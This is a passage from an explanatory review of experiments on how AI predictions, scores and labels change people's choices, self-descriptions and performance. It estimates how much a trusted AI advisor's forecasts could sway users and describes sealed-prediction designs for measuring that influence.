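Bauer and Gill had 566 people play as borrowers. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire. Most then heard that either a machine-learning model or a rule based on experts' judgements had used their answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. Some heard that the investor had seen this prediction before investing, and others heard that the investor had not. A comparison group that heard nothing about predictions returned 12.15 units on average. The table shows what the others returned.

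| Predictor | Had the investor seen the prediction? | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Repayments moved towards the prediction in every row. An advisor that talks only to its user is most like the model whose prediction the investor had not seen. With that model, a favourable prediction raised repayments (*d* of about 0.2) and an unfavourable one lowered them (*d* of about 0.3), but neither change was quite statistically significant after adjustment for age, gender and other characteristics.

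The borrowers made these choices before learning their own prediction. They said how much they would return if it was favourable and how much if it was unfavourable. This let Bauer and Gill see how the same person responded to both predictions. But answering the two questions together may have suggested to borrowers that their answers ought to differ, which would exaggerate the effect. On the other hand, a prediction that someone has received might affect them more than one they only imagine.

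### When a human overrides the score

Borrowers returned the least when the investor had seen the model's unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. They guessed that such an investor expected only 5.8 units back, while the comparison group guessed 12.6. Bauer and Gill think that borrowers felt less guilty about keeping more money because the investor had been warned and did not seem to mind.

Borrowers did not use this excuse when the investor had overridden the experts. They guessed that this investor also expected little back (6.4 units), but they still returned about 12. They believed that investors considered the experts more accurate than the model (73% compared with 64%), so overriding the experts may have seemed more generous than overriding the model. Investors actually rated the two about equally, though there were only 25 of them.

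When the investor had not seen the prediction, whether it came from the model or from experts made almost no difference. Borrowers who thought the predictor more accurate did not change their view of what the investor expected more than other borrowers did. This is evidence against predictive authority as the explanation, because borrowers who trusted the predictor more should have reacted more. Bauer and Gill suggest that the prediction worked as an anchor, a starting point from which people judged what others expected of them.

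Most of the influence came from predictions that went against a borrower's inclinations. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to identify borrowers who were inclined to repay. These borrowers returned 13.7 units without a prediction, but 9.5 when the investor had seen a prediction that they would return little. Less cooperative borrowers went from 9.4 units to 12.5 when the model predicted that they would return a lot. Predictions that matched people's inclinations had no significant effect. Because borrowers' behaviour shifted towards what the model predicted, the model was 19% more accurate when borrowers and investors both knew its predictions.

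### Givers who saw a forecast of their generosity

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, expected people to go against an AI's prediction. They gave 754 people £2 each to divide with a stranger, who had to accept whatever they sent. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each person's age, education, income and other details to predict whether they would send up to a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. In testing, the model was right about 62% of the time.

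One group saw the prediction and another did not. For a third group, a human overseer decided whether to show it. The three overseers regularly used AI tools and had tried out the model, and two of them let participants see the predictions.

| What participants saw | Average share sent |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 35.8% |
| The AI's prediction | 31.5% |
| The AI's prediction, after an overseer approved the tool | 31.7% |
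| No prediction, because an overseer rejected the tool | 29.1% |

Gorny and colleagues planned to test whether predictions made people send amounts outside the predicted range, and found no such effect. But people who saw a prediction sent less. The first two groups differed by about nine pence, or a *d* of roughly 0.2.

People whose overseer had rejected the tool sent the least, but the gap between them and the people whose overseer had approved it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38). They also sent significantly less than the group in the first row. Neither of those two groups saw a prediction, so a prediction's content can't explain that difference. The people whose overseer had rejected the tool had read that a human expert did not find it helpful and had decided not to show them their prediction. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they were responding to unkind treatment, although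 the stranger they were sending to had no part in it.

Reactance, the urge to assert one's freedom, does not explain the results well. If participants had wanted to defy the predictions, they should have sent amounts outside the predicted range, but on average seeing a prediction did not make them do so. The only sign of defiance was among people who scored above the median on a reactance questionnaire. In that group, those who saw the AI's prediction ended up 3.6 percentage points further below their predicted range than those who saw none. However, this analysis was exploratory and covered fewer than half the participants, who filled in the questionnaire after making their choice.

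Another possibility is that the predicted range made smaller gifts seem normal. Many people split money equally, and an equal split is at the top of the middle range. Someone who reads "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points" may conclude that 60 is an ordinary amount. But Gorny and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups in what people thought others would give or in what they considered appropriate. It therefore remains unclear why the predictions reduced giving.

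An older experiment, described by Gorny and colleagues, provides better evidence of reactance. In 1975, Hannah and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of card designs and told them that a personality test had predicted their choices. People went against the predictions more often when told that the test was moderately or highly accurate than when told that its accuracy was low. But participants received the same payment whatever they chose, so they lost no money by defying the test.

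### Applicants who guess what an AI wants

People may also change their behaviour because they expect an AI to assess them, even if they have not seen any prediction. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of this effect, with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those facing the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59, on a scale from 1 to 7) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). Both differences have an effect size (*d*) of a little over 0.4. In a representative American sample of 1,166 people, the effect size was 0.30.

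The participants thought an AI would give more weight to analytical ability than a human assessor would. To test whether this belief caused the change, Goergen and colleagues asked some people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. These people then presented themselves as no more analytical than people facing a human assessor. In another study, participants read that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and wrote down a reason why. They presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human. This is good evidence that the belief matters, although the instructions in the latter study also hinted at what the algorithm might score highly.

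The effect was smaller when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own qualities, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join an exclusive research pool. People who would be assessed by an algorithm ranked their analytical qualities higher, but the correlation was only 0.11, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. A field test with 278 freelancers applying for a job gave a similar estimate of 0.25, though Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable. In another study, some people were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Their answers fell about halfway between those of people assessed only by an AI and those of people assessed only by a human.

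These experiments measured how people described themselves, and someone who claims to be analytical may go on solving problems as before. In *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of this research, de Bellis says that "we become what we believe AI wants to see", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

Self-descriptions can still affect who gets a job. In one of the studies, people described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. If an employer accepted only applicants who scored above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking, 27% of people would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. This figure probably overstates the assessor's influence, since some people would have given different answers the second time anyway. The average score in the same study was 5.42 when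 nobody was assessing, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI, which suggests that human assessors also make people exaggerate, but less than AI assessors do.

### Who believes an invented forecast?

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people believe predictions about themselves. In the study, 238 people played an investment game and completed sham astrology and personality assessments. Each person then read invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones.

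People found the favourable AI predictions fairly convincing, rating their validity at an estimated 5.1 out of 7. They rated the personality predictions about the same and the astrological ones 0.66 points lower. They were more cautious about relying on the AI, rating its reliability 0.9 points below its validity. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower for validity than favourable ones, whatever their source, which put unfavourable AI predictions at about 3.9, close to the middle of the scale.

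People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's predictions. For each extra point they gave the astrological predictions, they rated the AI's 0.31 points higher on average, after adjustment for their ratings of the personality predictions and many other characteristics. People who believed in the paranormal also found the AI's predictions more convincing. Lee and colleagues found no clear evidence that analytical thinkers were more or less likely to believe any of the predictions.

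The researchers interpret these results as a kind of superstition about AI. A simpler explanation is possible. Each person rated all three sources on the same questions, so someone who tends to give high ratings would appear to believe in both astrology and AI. People also often accept vague descriptions that could fit almost anyone as accurate accounts of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The study shows that invented forecasts can be convincing, but it measured only what people thought of the predictions, not whether they later invested differently.

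### Puzzles with a pretend assistant

If people believe that an AI is helping them, they might perform better even when it does nothing, much as patients can feel better after taking a dummy tablet. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They told some of the 369 people in their first experiment that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the puzzles to suit them. They told others that it would adjust the puzzles according to their mistakes, and the rest that they would get no help. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone.

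People expected to do better with the AI, but their error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher with the sham AI, but again their errors did not differ significantly.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. People who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well, so this correlation does not show that high expectations helped. When Kosch and colleagues raised expectations experimentally, people did not make significantly fewer errors, which makes ability the more likely explanation for the correlation.

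Other studies have found some changes in behaviour. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which people responded faster with a sham AI. Telling people that the AI was bad did not lower their expectations, so a warning may do little to stop people from expecting too much. Villa and colleagues found that people took more risks in a card game when they expected a sham technology to improve their thinking. People can take more risks just by being more confident, without the skill they would need to make fewer mistakes.

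### An ordinary mouse with an AI label

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning tested whether an AI label could improve a simple physical skill. They had 28 students use the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. In one, the mouse had no AI. In another, AI would predict the student's movements, correct jerky ones and speed up long ones. In the third, a sensor on the student's other hand would measure heart rate and sweating so that AI could adapt the mouse to the student's body. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the predictive AI seem real.

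Each student made 675 clicks on targets of different sizes at different distances. The experiment used Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, which gives the difficulty of reaching a target in bits. If *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width, then:

$$\text{difficulty} = \log_2\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{throughput} = \frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{movement time}}$$

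For example, a target 16 cm away and 2 cm wide has a difficulty of 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.8 seconds has a throughput of 5 bits per second. To avoid rewarding careless speed, the researchers replaced the target's width with a measure of how scattered the student's clicks were.

| Average result | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
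| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0–100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Ease of use (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about 1.6 standard deviations, but throughput, missed clicks and workload did not differ significantly. The students found the mouse with the supposed biosensor harder to use, but this difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

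The rise in expectations may partly reflect how the researchers asked about them. Students had just heard how the AI would help when they were asked how well they would do compared with the other versions, so some may have repeated what the description implied. But nobody said they suspected a deception, even when asked directly, and several described the predictive version as smoother or faster. Several also wondered whether the improvement came from practice.

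The experiment had only 28 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Von Felten and colleagues chose this number to give an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, here a *d* of about 0.5 if both AI descriptions worked equally well. Under the same assumptions, they would have missed a *d* of 0.2 more than 80% of the time.

Some of their measurements were more precise than this suggests, because they compared each student with himself or herself. The published averages and test statistics imply that the biosensor label could have raised throughput by at most about 0.2 bits per second, or 4%. But the predictive AI label could have reduced missed clicks from 9% to about 7%, and the biosensor label could have reduced workload by about nine points out of 100. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large gain in pointing speed, but weak evidence that the labels had no effect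 on errors or workload.

### Why choices change more easily than skills

In these experiments, an AI label or score most clearly changed what people expected and how they described themselves. It sometimes also changed their choices about small amounts of money. It seldom changed how well they performed a task, although participants in Kloft and colleagues' study did respond faster. A plausible reason is that people can decide to return less money or to call themselves analytical, but deciding to make fewer mistakes does not give them the skill.

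People's beliefs about an AI do not always affect their choices. Von Felten and colleagues cite work by Leffrang and Mueller, who described an ordinary statistical model as "AI". The label changed how people saw the model, but not how much they followed its advice.

The experiments that found no effect on skill used short tasks like puzzles and clicking, which gave people little time to practise or give up. A student who hears that she will probably fail a course could study less for months. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether an AI's forecast could affect their performance in that way.

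## How much influence a trusted AI advisor could have through predictions alone

Nobody has followed people for months after an AI advisor told them what they would probably do, so any estimate of how much such a forecast could change their behaviour has to start from related cases. The table gives each effect as a *d* unless otherwise noted.

| Source of the expectation | Outcome | First estimate | Best current estimate | How long it lasts |
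|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers given false test results | Pupils' IQ | 1.0 (15 points, first grade) | 0.1 on average, 0.2 if the teacher is new to the pupils | Measured within a school year |
| Teachers' own expectations | Achievement | 0.17 (simple average) | 0.07 (weighted by study size) | Fades more often than it grows |
| Stereotype | Women's mathematics scores | −0.82 | −0.01 | Measured in one session |
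| Stereotype | Black students' test scores | −1.1 | Unknown until the large study reports | Measured in one session |
| Confident doctor or dummy treatment | Symptoms | 0.6 (64% recovered, against 39%) | 0.26 if patients report them, 0.13 if observers do | At least a week in the laboratory |
| Genetic risk result | Health and habits | Changes in endurance and fullness | 0.12 for diet, −0.03 for exercise, neither significant | Minutes for false results, no reliable effect of real ones months later |
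| One's own prediction | Acting on it | 1.3 (31% volunteered, against 4%) | Between 0.1 and 0.25 | 0.08 after a year in one trial |
| Election forecast | Voting | 7 points lower in a game | Unknown for real elections, probably smaller | Unknown |
| AI's hidden prediction | Leaving a sure dollar | 0.38 | 0.67, from one team | Five rounds in one sitting |
| AI's score, shown only to the borrower | Money returned | 0.2 to 0.3, not quite significant | No replication | One decision |
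| Sham AI help | Errors and speed | No significant change | At most 4% faster pointing | Measured in one session |

The rows are only roughly comparable. In the doctor's case, for example, the first figure compares a confident doctor with an uncertain one, while the later figures compare a dummy treatment with no treatment.

### Why the later estimates are smaller

Most of the famous early results came from small studies. Larger studies and registered reports later found much smaller effects, and the effect of stereotypes on women's mathematics scores almost disappeared.

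Some estimates also fell because later studies measured something different. The treadmill experiment, for example, measured people's immediate response to a false genetic result, while the later trials followed people's habits after real results.

The effect of the AI's hidden prediction is the exception. It rose from 0.38 in the first study to 0.67 when the researchers pooled two studies. But the same team ran both, and most of the other estimates also seemed reliable until other researchers repeated the work.

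Expectations also change what people report more than what others can measure. In the placebo trials, the effect was twice as large when patients rated themselves as when an observer rated them. Students expected a supposed AI mouse to help them a lot, but it did not make them significantly faster. Part of this gap is probably politeness towards the experimenter, but pain and worry are experiences, so feeling less of them is a real benefit. An advisor that tells a user she will find an interview stressful will therefore probably affect how stressed she feels more than how well she answers. The effect on choices falls somewhere in between, because people can change their choices at will but usually already have reasons for them.

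### From effect sizes to people

To turn *d* into a number of people, imagine that everyone has some inclination to enrol on a course, that these inclinations form a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point enrols. A forecast that raises all the inclinations by *d* standard deviations carries some people past that point. If a share *p* would have enrolled anyway, the new share is

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\right)$$

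where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The number of people who change their choice depends on how evenly balanced it was.

| *d* | Extra people in 100, if 50 would have enrolled anyway | Extra people in 100, if 10 would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 25 | 17 |

The last row is the two-box experiment. Its odds ratio of 3.39 becomes a *d* through another standard formula:

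$$d = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln(3.39) \approx 0.67$$

The estimate below leaves out the 0.67 from the box game because it is a poor guide to what an ordinary forecast would do. The game rewarded people whom the AI had expected to leave the dollar, and it kept the prediction hidden. An advisor that could change the behaviour of 25 people in 100 with a sentence would be very powerful, but the game doesn't show that an ordinary forecast could do this.

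### Recommendations and arguments

An advisor can make a prediction ("You will probably drop out by March"), give a recommendation ("Don't enrol"), or argue by giving reasons not to enrol. Advisors often mix all three, and most research on AI advice has measured the effects of recommendations and arguments.

People often say they follow an AI's recommendations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% said so even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

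The trial shows that people are willing to act on what an AI tells them, but not how many of the three quarters who said they followed its advice would otherwise have acted differently. Someone told to walk more may already have been planning to. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, though the two groups had received different kinds of advice. Nobody checked what people in either group actually did.

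Experiments on persuasion are better evidence on that question, because they compare behaviour between randomly assigned groups. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. If half the people would have signed anyway, that would be a *d* of about 0.3 to 0.5.

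A conversation like this contains far more than a forecast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and other human persuaders. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's attitudes moved. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A forecast alone contains one claim, so on this evidence it should change attitudes much less than a conversation.

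The same reasoning is weaker for actions. In the petition experiments, concentrating on facts about the issue changed attitudes a lot but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. Another strategy, identity labelling, is closer to prediction because it tells people what kind of person they are, much as researchers once told pupils that they were tidy. It raised signing by between 16 and 21 points. But the AI also asked people to sign and kept talking to them, so the effect of the label alone is unknown.

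A small Russian experiment compared bare statements with reasoned ones more directly. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had people answer moral dilemmas after hearing unconventional answers from what they took to be an AI. People moved closer to the AI's answers when it added a sentence or two of justification than when it gave the answer alone (*d* = 0.80). With 165 people divided among four groups, the size of the difference is uncertain. The AI was also judging what was right, not predicting what the listener would do. Still, the result suggests that giving reasons for a forecast would add to its influence.

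### What could make an AI advisor stronger

A real record of accuracy is the most obvious advantage an AI could have over a teacher with a false list of names. There is good evidence that a good record makes people rely more on a predictor. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people short histories of successful and failed predictions and asked whether they would count on the next one. People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on an AI's next prediction when most of its predictions had succeeded than when most had failed. The difference was 61 points for a human forecaster and 30 for dice. About four in five of the people who had seen only dice then chose to see an AI's predictions over a human's.

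These were predictions about share prices. People seem slower to learn from an AI's record when the predictions are about themselves. Another version of the paper on the box experiments, Naito and Shirado's *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), reports that the AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, while participants' average belief in its accuracy stayed at about 58%.

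People may also believe a forecast without acting on it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets in which people made a numerical estimate, saw an advisor's and could then revise their own. They moved 37% of the way towards the advisor's estimate when the advisor was described neutrally, and 48% when the advisor seemed to be of high quality. If a student thinks she has a 70% chance of finishing a course and a trusted advisor says 30%, moving 48% of the way would lower her estimate to 51%. That is a large change in belief, but the studies of sham AI help found large changes in expectations with almost no change in performance.

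An AI advisor may also know a great deal about its user. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model people's personal details raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. That gain is real but small (*d* of about 0.12), and it concerns recommendations rather than predictions. Personal knowledge may matter more by keeping people willing to listen when they disagree. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' responses to everyday dilemmas. People most often wanted to consult the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40% of choices). They were more guarded about letting an AI act on their behalf, rejecting all three advisors in 38% of those choices, compared with 12% of choices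 about whom to consult.

The timing of a prediction also affects how much influence it has. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, asked people to watch clips from a television game show and predict whether a contestant would share the prize or try to steal it. Some clips came with a message that an algorithm had rated stealing very likely or very unlikely. Without these messages, people put the chance of stealing 6 points higher for the clips rated very likely than for those rated very unlikely. The gap grew to 38 points when people saw the message before the clip, but only to 16 when they saw it afterwards. An advisor therefore has more influence over someone who asks before thinking the matter through. But the contestants were strangers, whereas most people already have some view of their own abilities and intentions, so a forecast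 about themselves is more like a message shown after the clip.

Repetition could matter a great deal, but nobody has tested it with AI forecasts. Suppose each forecast has an effect *e*, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many forecasts, the total approaches

$$e + re + r^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

If half of a forecast's effect survives from one week to the next, weekly forecasts eventually have twice the influence of a single forecast, and if 90% survives, they have ten times as much. The closest evidence points to the lower end of this range, since the effects of successive teachers' expectations do not add up much over the years. However, the pupils who became tidier had been told many times that they were tidy.

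A teacher's mistakes affect one class, and different teachers' mistakes partly cancel out. A widely used AI could make the same mistake about the same kind of person everywhere. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate of 800 million users for GPT-4o, and surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users, which would be up to 160 million people, regularly ask for personal advice. If 1% of those 160 million heard a discouraging forecast about an evenly balanced choice, and the forecast changed the decisions of 2 to 4% of those who heard it, between 32,000 and 64,000 people would choose differently. This is a calculation from assumed rates, not an experimental finding, and having more users doesn't make each forecast more influential. But an effect too small for any user to notice could still matter to a college or a profession.

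Finally, institutions may act on a forecast. If a college sees that an AI expects a student to drop out and gives her place to someone else, it hardly matters whether she believes the forecast. This mechanism has the best support, because teachers who expect more of pupils teach them harder material, and lenders charge risky borrowers more. The size of the effect would depend on the institution's rules, so the psychological experiments can't be used to estimate it in general.

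### What could make it weaker

Reactance could make people more likely to defy an advisor with a good record, since people in the 1975 card experiment defied predictions more often when they thought the predictions were accurate. The modern evidence is weaker, because Gorny and colleagues found signs of defiance only among people with high reactance scores. Reactance probably reduces the average effect of predictions a little, and may reverse it for some users.

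Rival sources of information matter more. False test scores had almost no effect once teachers had known their pupils for a few weeks, and people told they were genetically prone to stress seem to have trusted their own experience instead. A user who can consult friends, colleagues and past results has similar protection, but she may come to consult them less. In *Tailored to you* (2026), after a week of asking chatbots for advice, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend (*d* = 0.62) or an expert (*d* = 0.66). With some versions of the chatbot, they also became less comfortable asking other people. The control group used a chatbot too, so the comparison can't show that using one caused the change.

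The evidence is less clear on whether being an AI makes an advisor more or less influential. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which knowing the source did make a difference. In one, people were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they did not know which was which.

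Labels affect ratings more consistently. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI-written advice higher when it carried an expert's label than when it had no label (*d* = 0.47). A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* helps to reconcile some of these results, as it found that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only judge its quality. These findings don't suggest that a forecast has more influence simply because it comes from an AI, and in the hypothetical job and data-plan stories the human experts' predictions had more influence.

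A mostly accurate advisor also has fewer opportunities to change what users do. If it correctly foresees that a user will finish her course, she was going to finish anyway. In the lending game, only predictions that went against borrowers' inclinations clearly changed what they returned. Suppose such a prediction changes the choice of 10 people in 100, but only one prediction in five goes against the user's inclination. The advisor then changes 2 choices per 100 predictions. Greater accuracy may raise users' trust while reducing the number of predictions that could mislead them.

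Most effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation with an AI, its effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a related experiment, talking to an AI raised donations to charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, but about four and a half months later the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to donate. The effect of a single forecast, which gives the user no argument to remember, would probably not last longer. A forecast can still have lasting consequences if the user acts on it at once, because some decisions, such as not enrolling in September, are hard to reverse months later.

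### A range for a single forecast

Suppose a user who trusts an AI advisor asks it whether she would finish an evening course. Without a forecast, she would be as likely to enrol as not. The advisor gives her an unfavourable forecast once, with no reasons and no recommendation. Nobody else sees the forecast, nobody pays her to fulfil it, and she decides soon afterwards whether to enrol.

A reasonable estimate for this case is a *d* of 0.05 to 0.1, so the forecast would change the choice of about 2 to 4 users in 100. Several of the better estimates are in or near this range, including 0.07 for teachers' own expectations and 0.07 to 0.09 for asking people about their own behaviour. The true figure could be lower, since the effects of stereotypes on women's scores and of real genetic results on exercise were close to zero. The private AI scores in the lending game had larger effects, but these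 were not quite statistically significant and the stakes were small.

Those scores are a reason to allow for an effect of about 0.2, or 8 users in 100, when the user has no settled view, little other information and a decision to make immediately. For reported feelings such as pain, 0.2 to 0.3 is plausible even without these conditions. For skills, the immediate effect is probably close to zero, although a discouraged student who studies less for months could end up with much worse results.

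Persuasion has a considerably stronger effect than prediction alone. The petition conversations changed what 13 to 20 people in 100 did, three to ten times the estimate for a single forecast. An advisor that explains its forecast and recommends a course of action could have an effect closer to that of the conversations, but most of the extra influence would come from the explanation and the recommendation.

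The range would be too low if an advisor with a long, visible record of correct forecasts about a user kept repeating the same forecast. No experiment has combined these conditions. If each forecast had an effect of 0.1 and half of the accumulated effect survived until the next, the total would approach 0.2, and 8 users in 100 would choose differently. If 90% survived, the total would approach 1.0, or 34 users in 100. The rate at which the effect fades therefore matters more for a daily advisor than the exact size of the first effect, but nobody has measured that rate.

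## How to detect influence exerted through predictions

An AI advisor that steers its users can have the same accuracy record as one that only predicts what they will do. In the five-round box game, the AI's apparent accuracy rose even though its predictions never changed.

King and Mertens illustrate the problem with two imaginary police captains. A software fault makes their crime predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to every predicted hotspot, and the extra officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem right and the captain has no reason to look for a fault. The other uses the predictions only to share out the difficult shifts, and patrols each area as heavily as before. After a month she notices that the hotspots had no more crime than anywhere else, and starts looking for the fault.

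If doctors predict that a comatose patient will not recover, and withdraw life support for that reason, nobody can find out whether the prediction was wrong. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that accurate clinical models can therefore do harm. King and Mertens note that a control group in which nobody uses the predictions could expose wrong predictions, but that practical decisions often cannot wait for one.

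### Sealed predictions

The most direct test is to record a forecast for everyone but show it to only half of them, chosen at random. The other half's forecasts are sealed predictions, hidden from the person and from anyone else who could act on them. A sealed prediction cannot affect the outcome, so comparing it with what happens shows how accurately the advisor predicts. The difference between the two halves shows how much the forecast influences people.

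Suppose an advisor gives each student in a large group a 70% chance of dropping a course. Of the students who see this forecast, 70% drop the course, compared with 60% of those who don't. The forecast was ten points too high, but seeing it raised the dropout rate by ten points. Anyone who looked only at the students who saw it would therefore think it was perfectly accurate. The table compares this advisor with two others that make the same forecast.

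| Dropped, forecast sealed | Dropped, forecast shown | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Good foresight, no influence |
| 60% | 70% | Forecast too high, but partly self-fulfilling |
| 70% | 60% | Good foresight, but partly self-defeating |

The last advisor would look inaccurate in ordinary use, although it foresaw perfectly what the students would have done without it.

Researchers need to compare people who have the same forecast, some of whom see it and some of whom don't. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of dropping a course at 70% for half the students and 30% for the other half. Seeing the forecast raises the share who drop the course from 60% to 70% in the first group and lowers it from 40% to 30% in the second. Overall, 50% drop the course whether or not they see their forecast, so comparing all the students who saw one with all those who didn't would miss the effect.

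Leaks can also hide an effect. An advisor that expects a student to drop out might suggest an easier course or mention the refund deadline without stating its forecast. If it does this in both halves, the forecast is not sealed, and the measured influence will be too small. Withholding a forecast can also affect students, because one who asks for a forecast and gets none may assume the worst. It would help to tell everyone beforehand that a lottery decides who sees one.

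*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related design for medicine, in which a risk score guides the care of most patients but not of a holdout group. Without such a group, a model could be updated on data in which treatment has kept high-scoring patients well, and so underestimate the risk they would face untreated. A larger group makes the updated score more accurate but leaves more people without the score's benefits. The paper shows how to choose the group's size, using a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Comparing the holdout group with other patients would measure the combined effect of the score and the care it prompts, not the effect of the prediction alone.

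### How many people a test needs

With *n* people in each group, the standard error of *d*, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is about √(2/*n*). A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

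Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed. Studies of yes-or-no outcomes, such as dropping a course, need even more people because these outcomes carry less information about each person than a score does. The last column uses the earlier conversion from *d* to people and assumes that half the people would say yes anyway.

| True effect (*d*) | People per group, for a score | People per group, for a yes-or-no choice |
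|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | about 630 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | about 2,500 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | about 10,000 |

If a single forecast from an AI advisor has an effect of 0.05 to 0.1, as estimated above, testing it on an evenly balanced choice requires 2,500 to 10,000 people in each group. The genetic and mouse experiments were far smaller. A large AI company could easily find enough users, but most university laboratories could not.

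The test needs even more people if forecasts influence only those whose own plans they contradict, as the lending game suggests. If those people are a fifth of users, the average effect is a fifth as large, so the test needs 25 times as many people. Before showing any forecast, researchers can ask users what they expect to do. If they then analyse the users whose plans the forecast contradicts separately, the test needs only about five times as many people.

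*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a stronger intervention, in which each person is randomly given one of two predictions and the outcomes are compared. Its formula for the minimum group size gives 175 people when the outcome rates are 60% and 70%. But with groups of that size, the test would miss the effect about half the time, because a result exactly as large as the true effect would only just be significant, and chance would make the result smaller about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 360 people per group.

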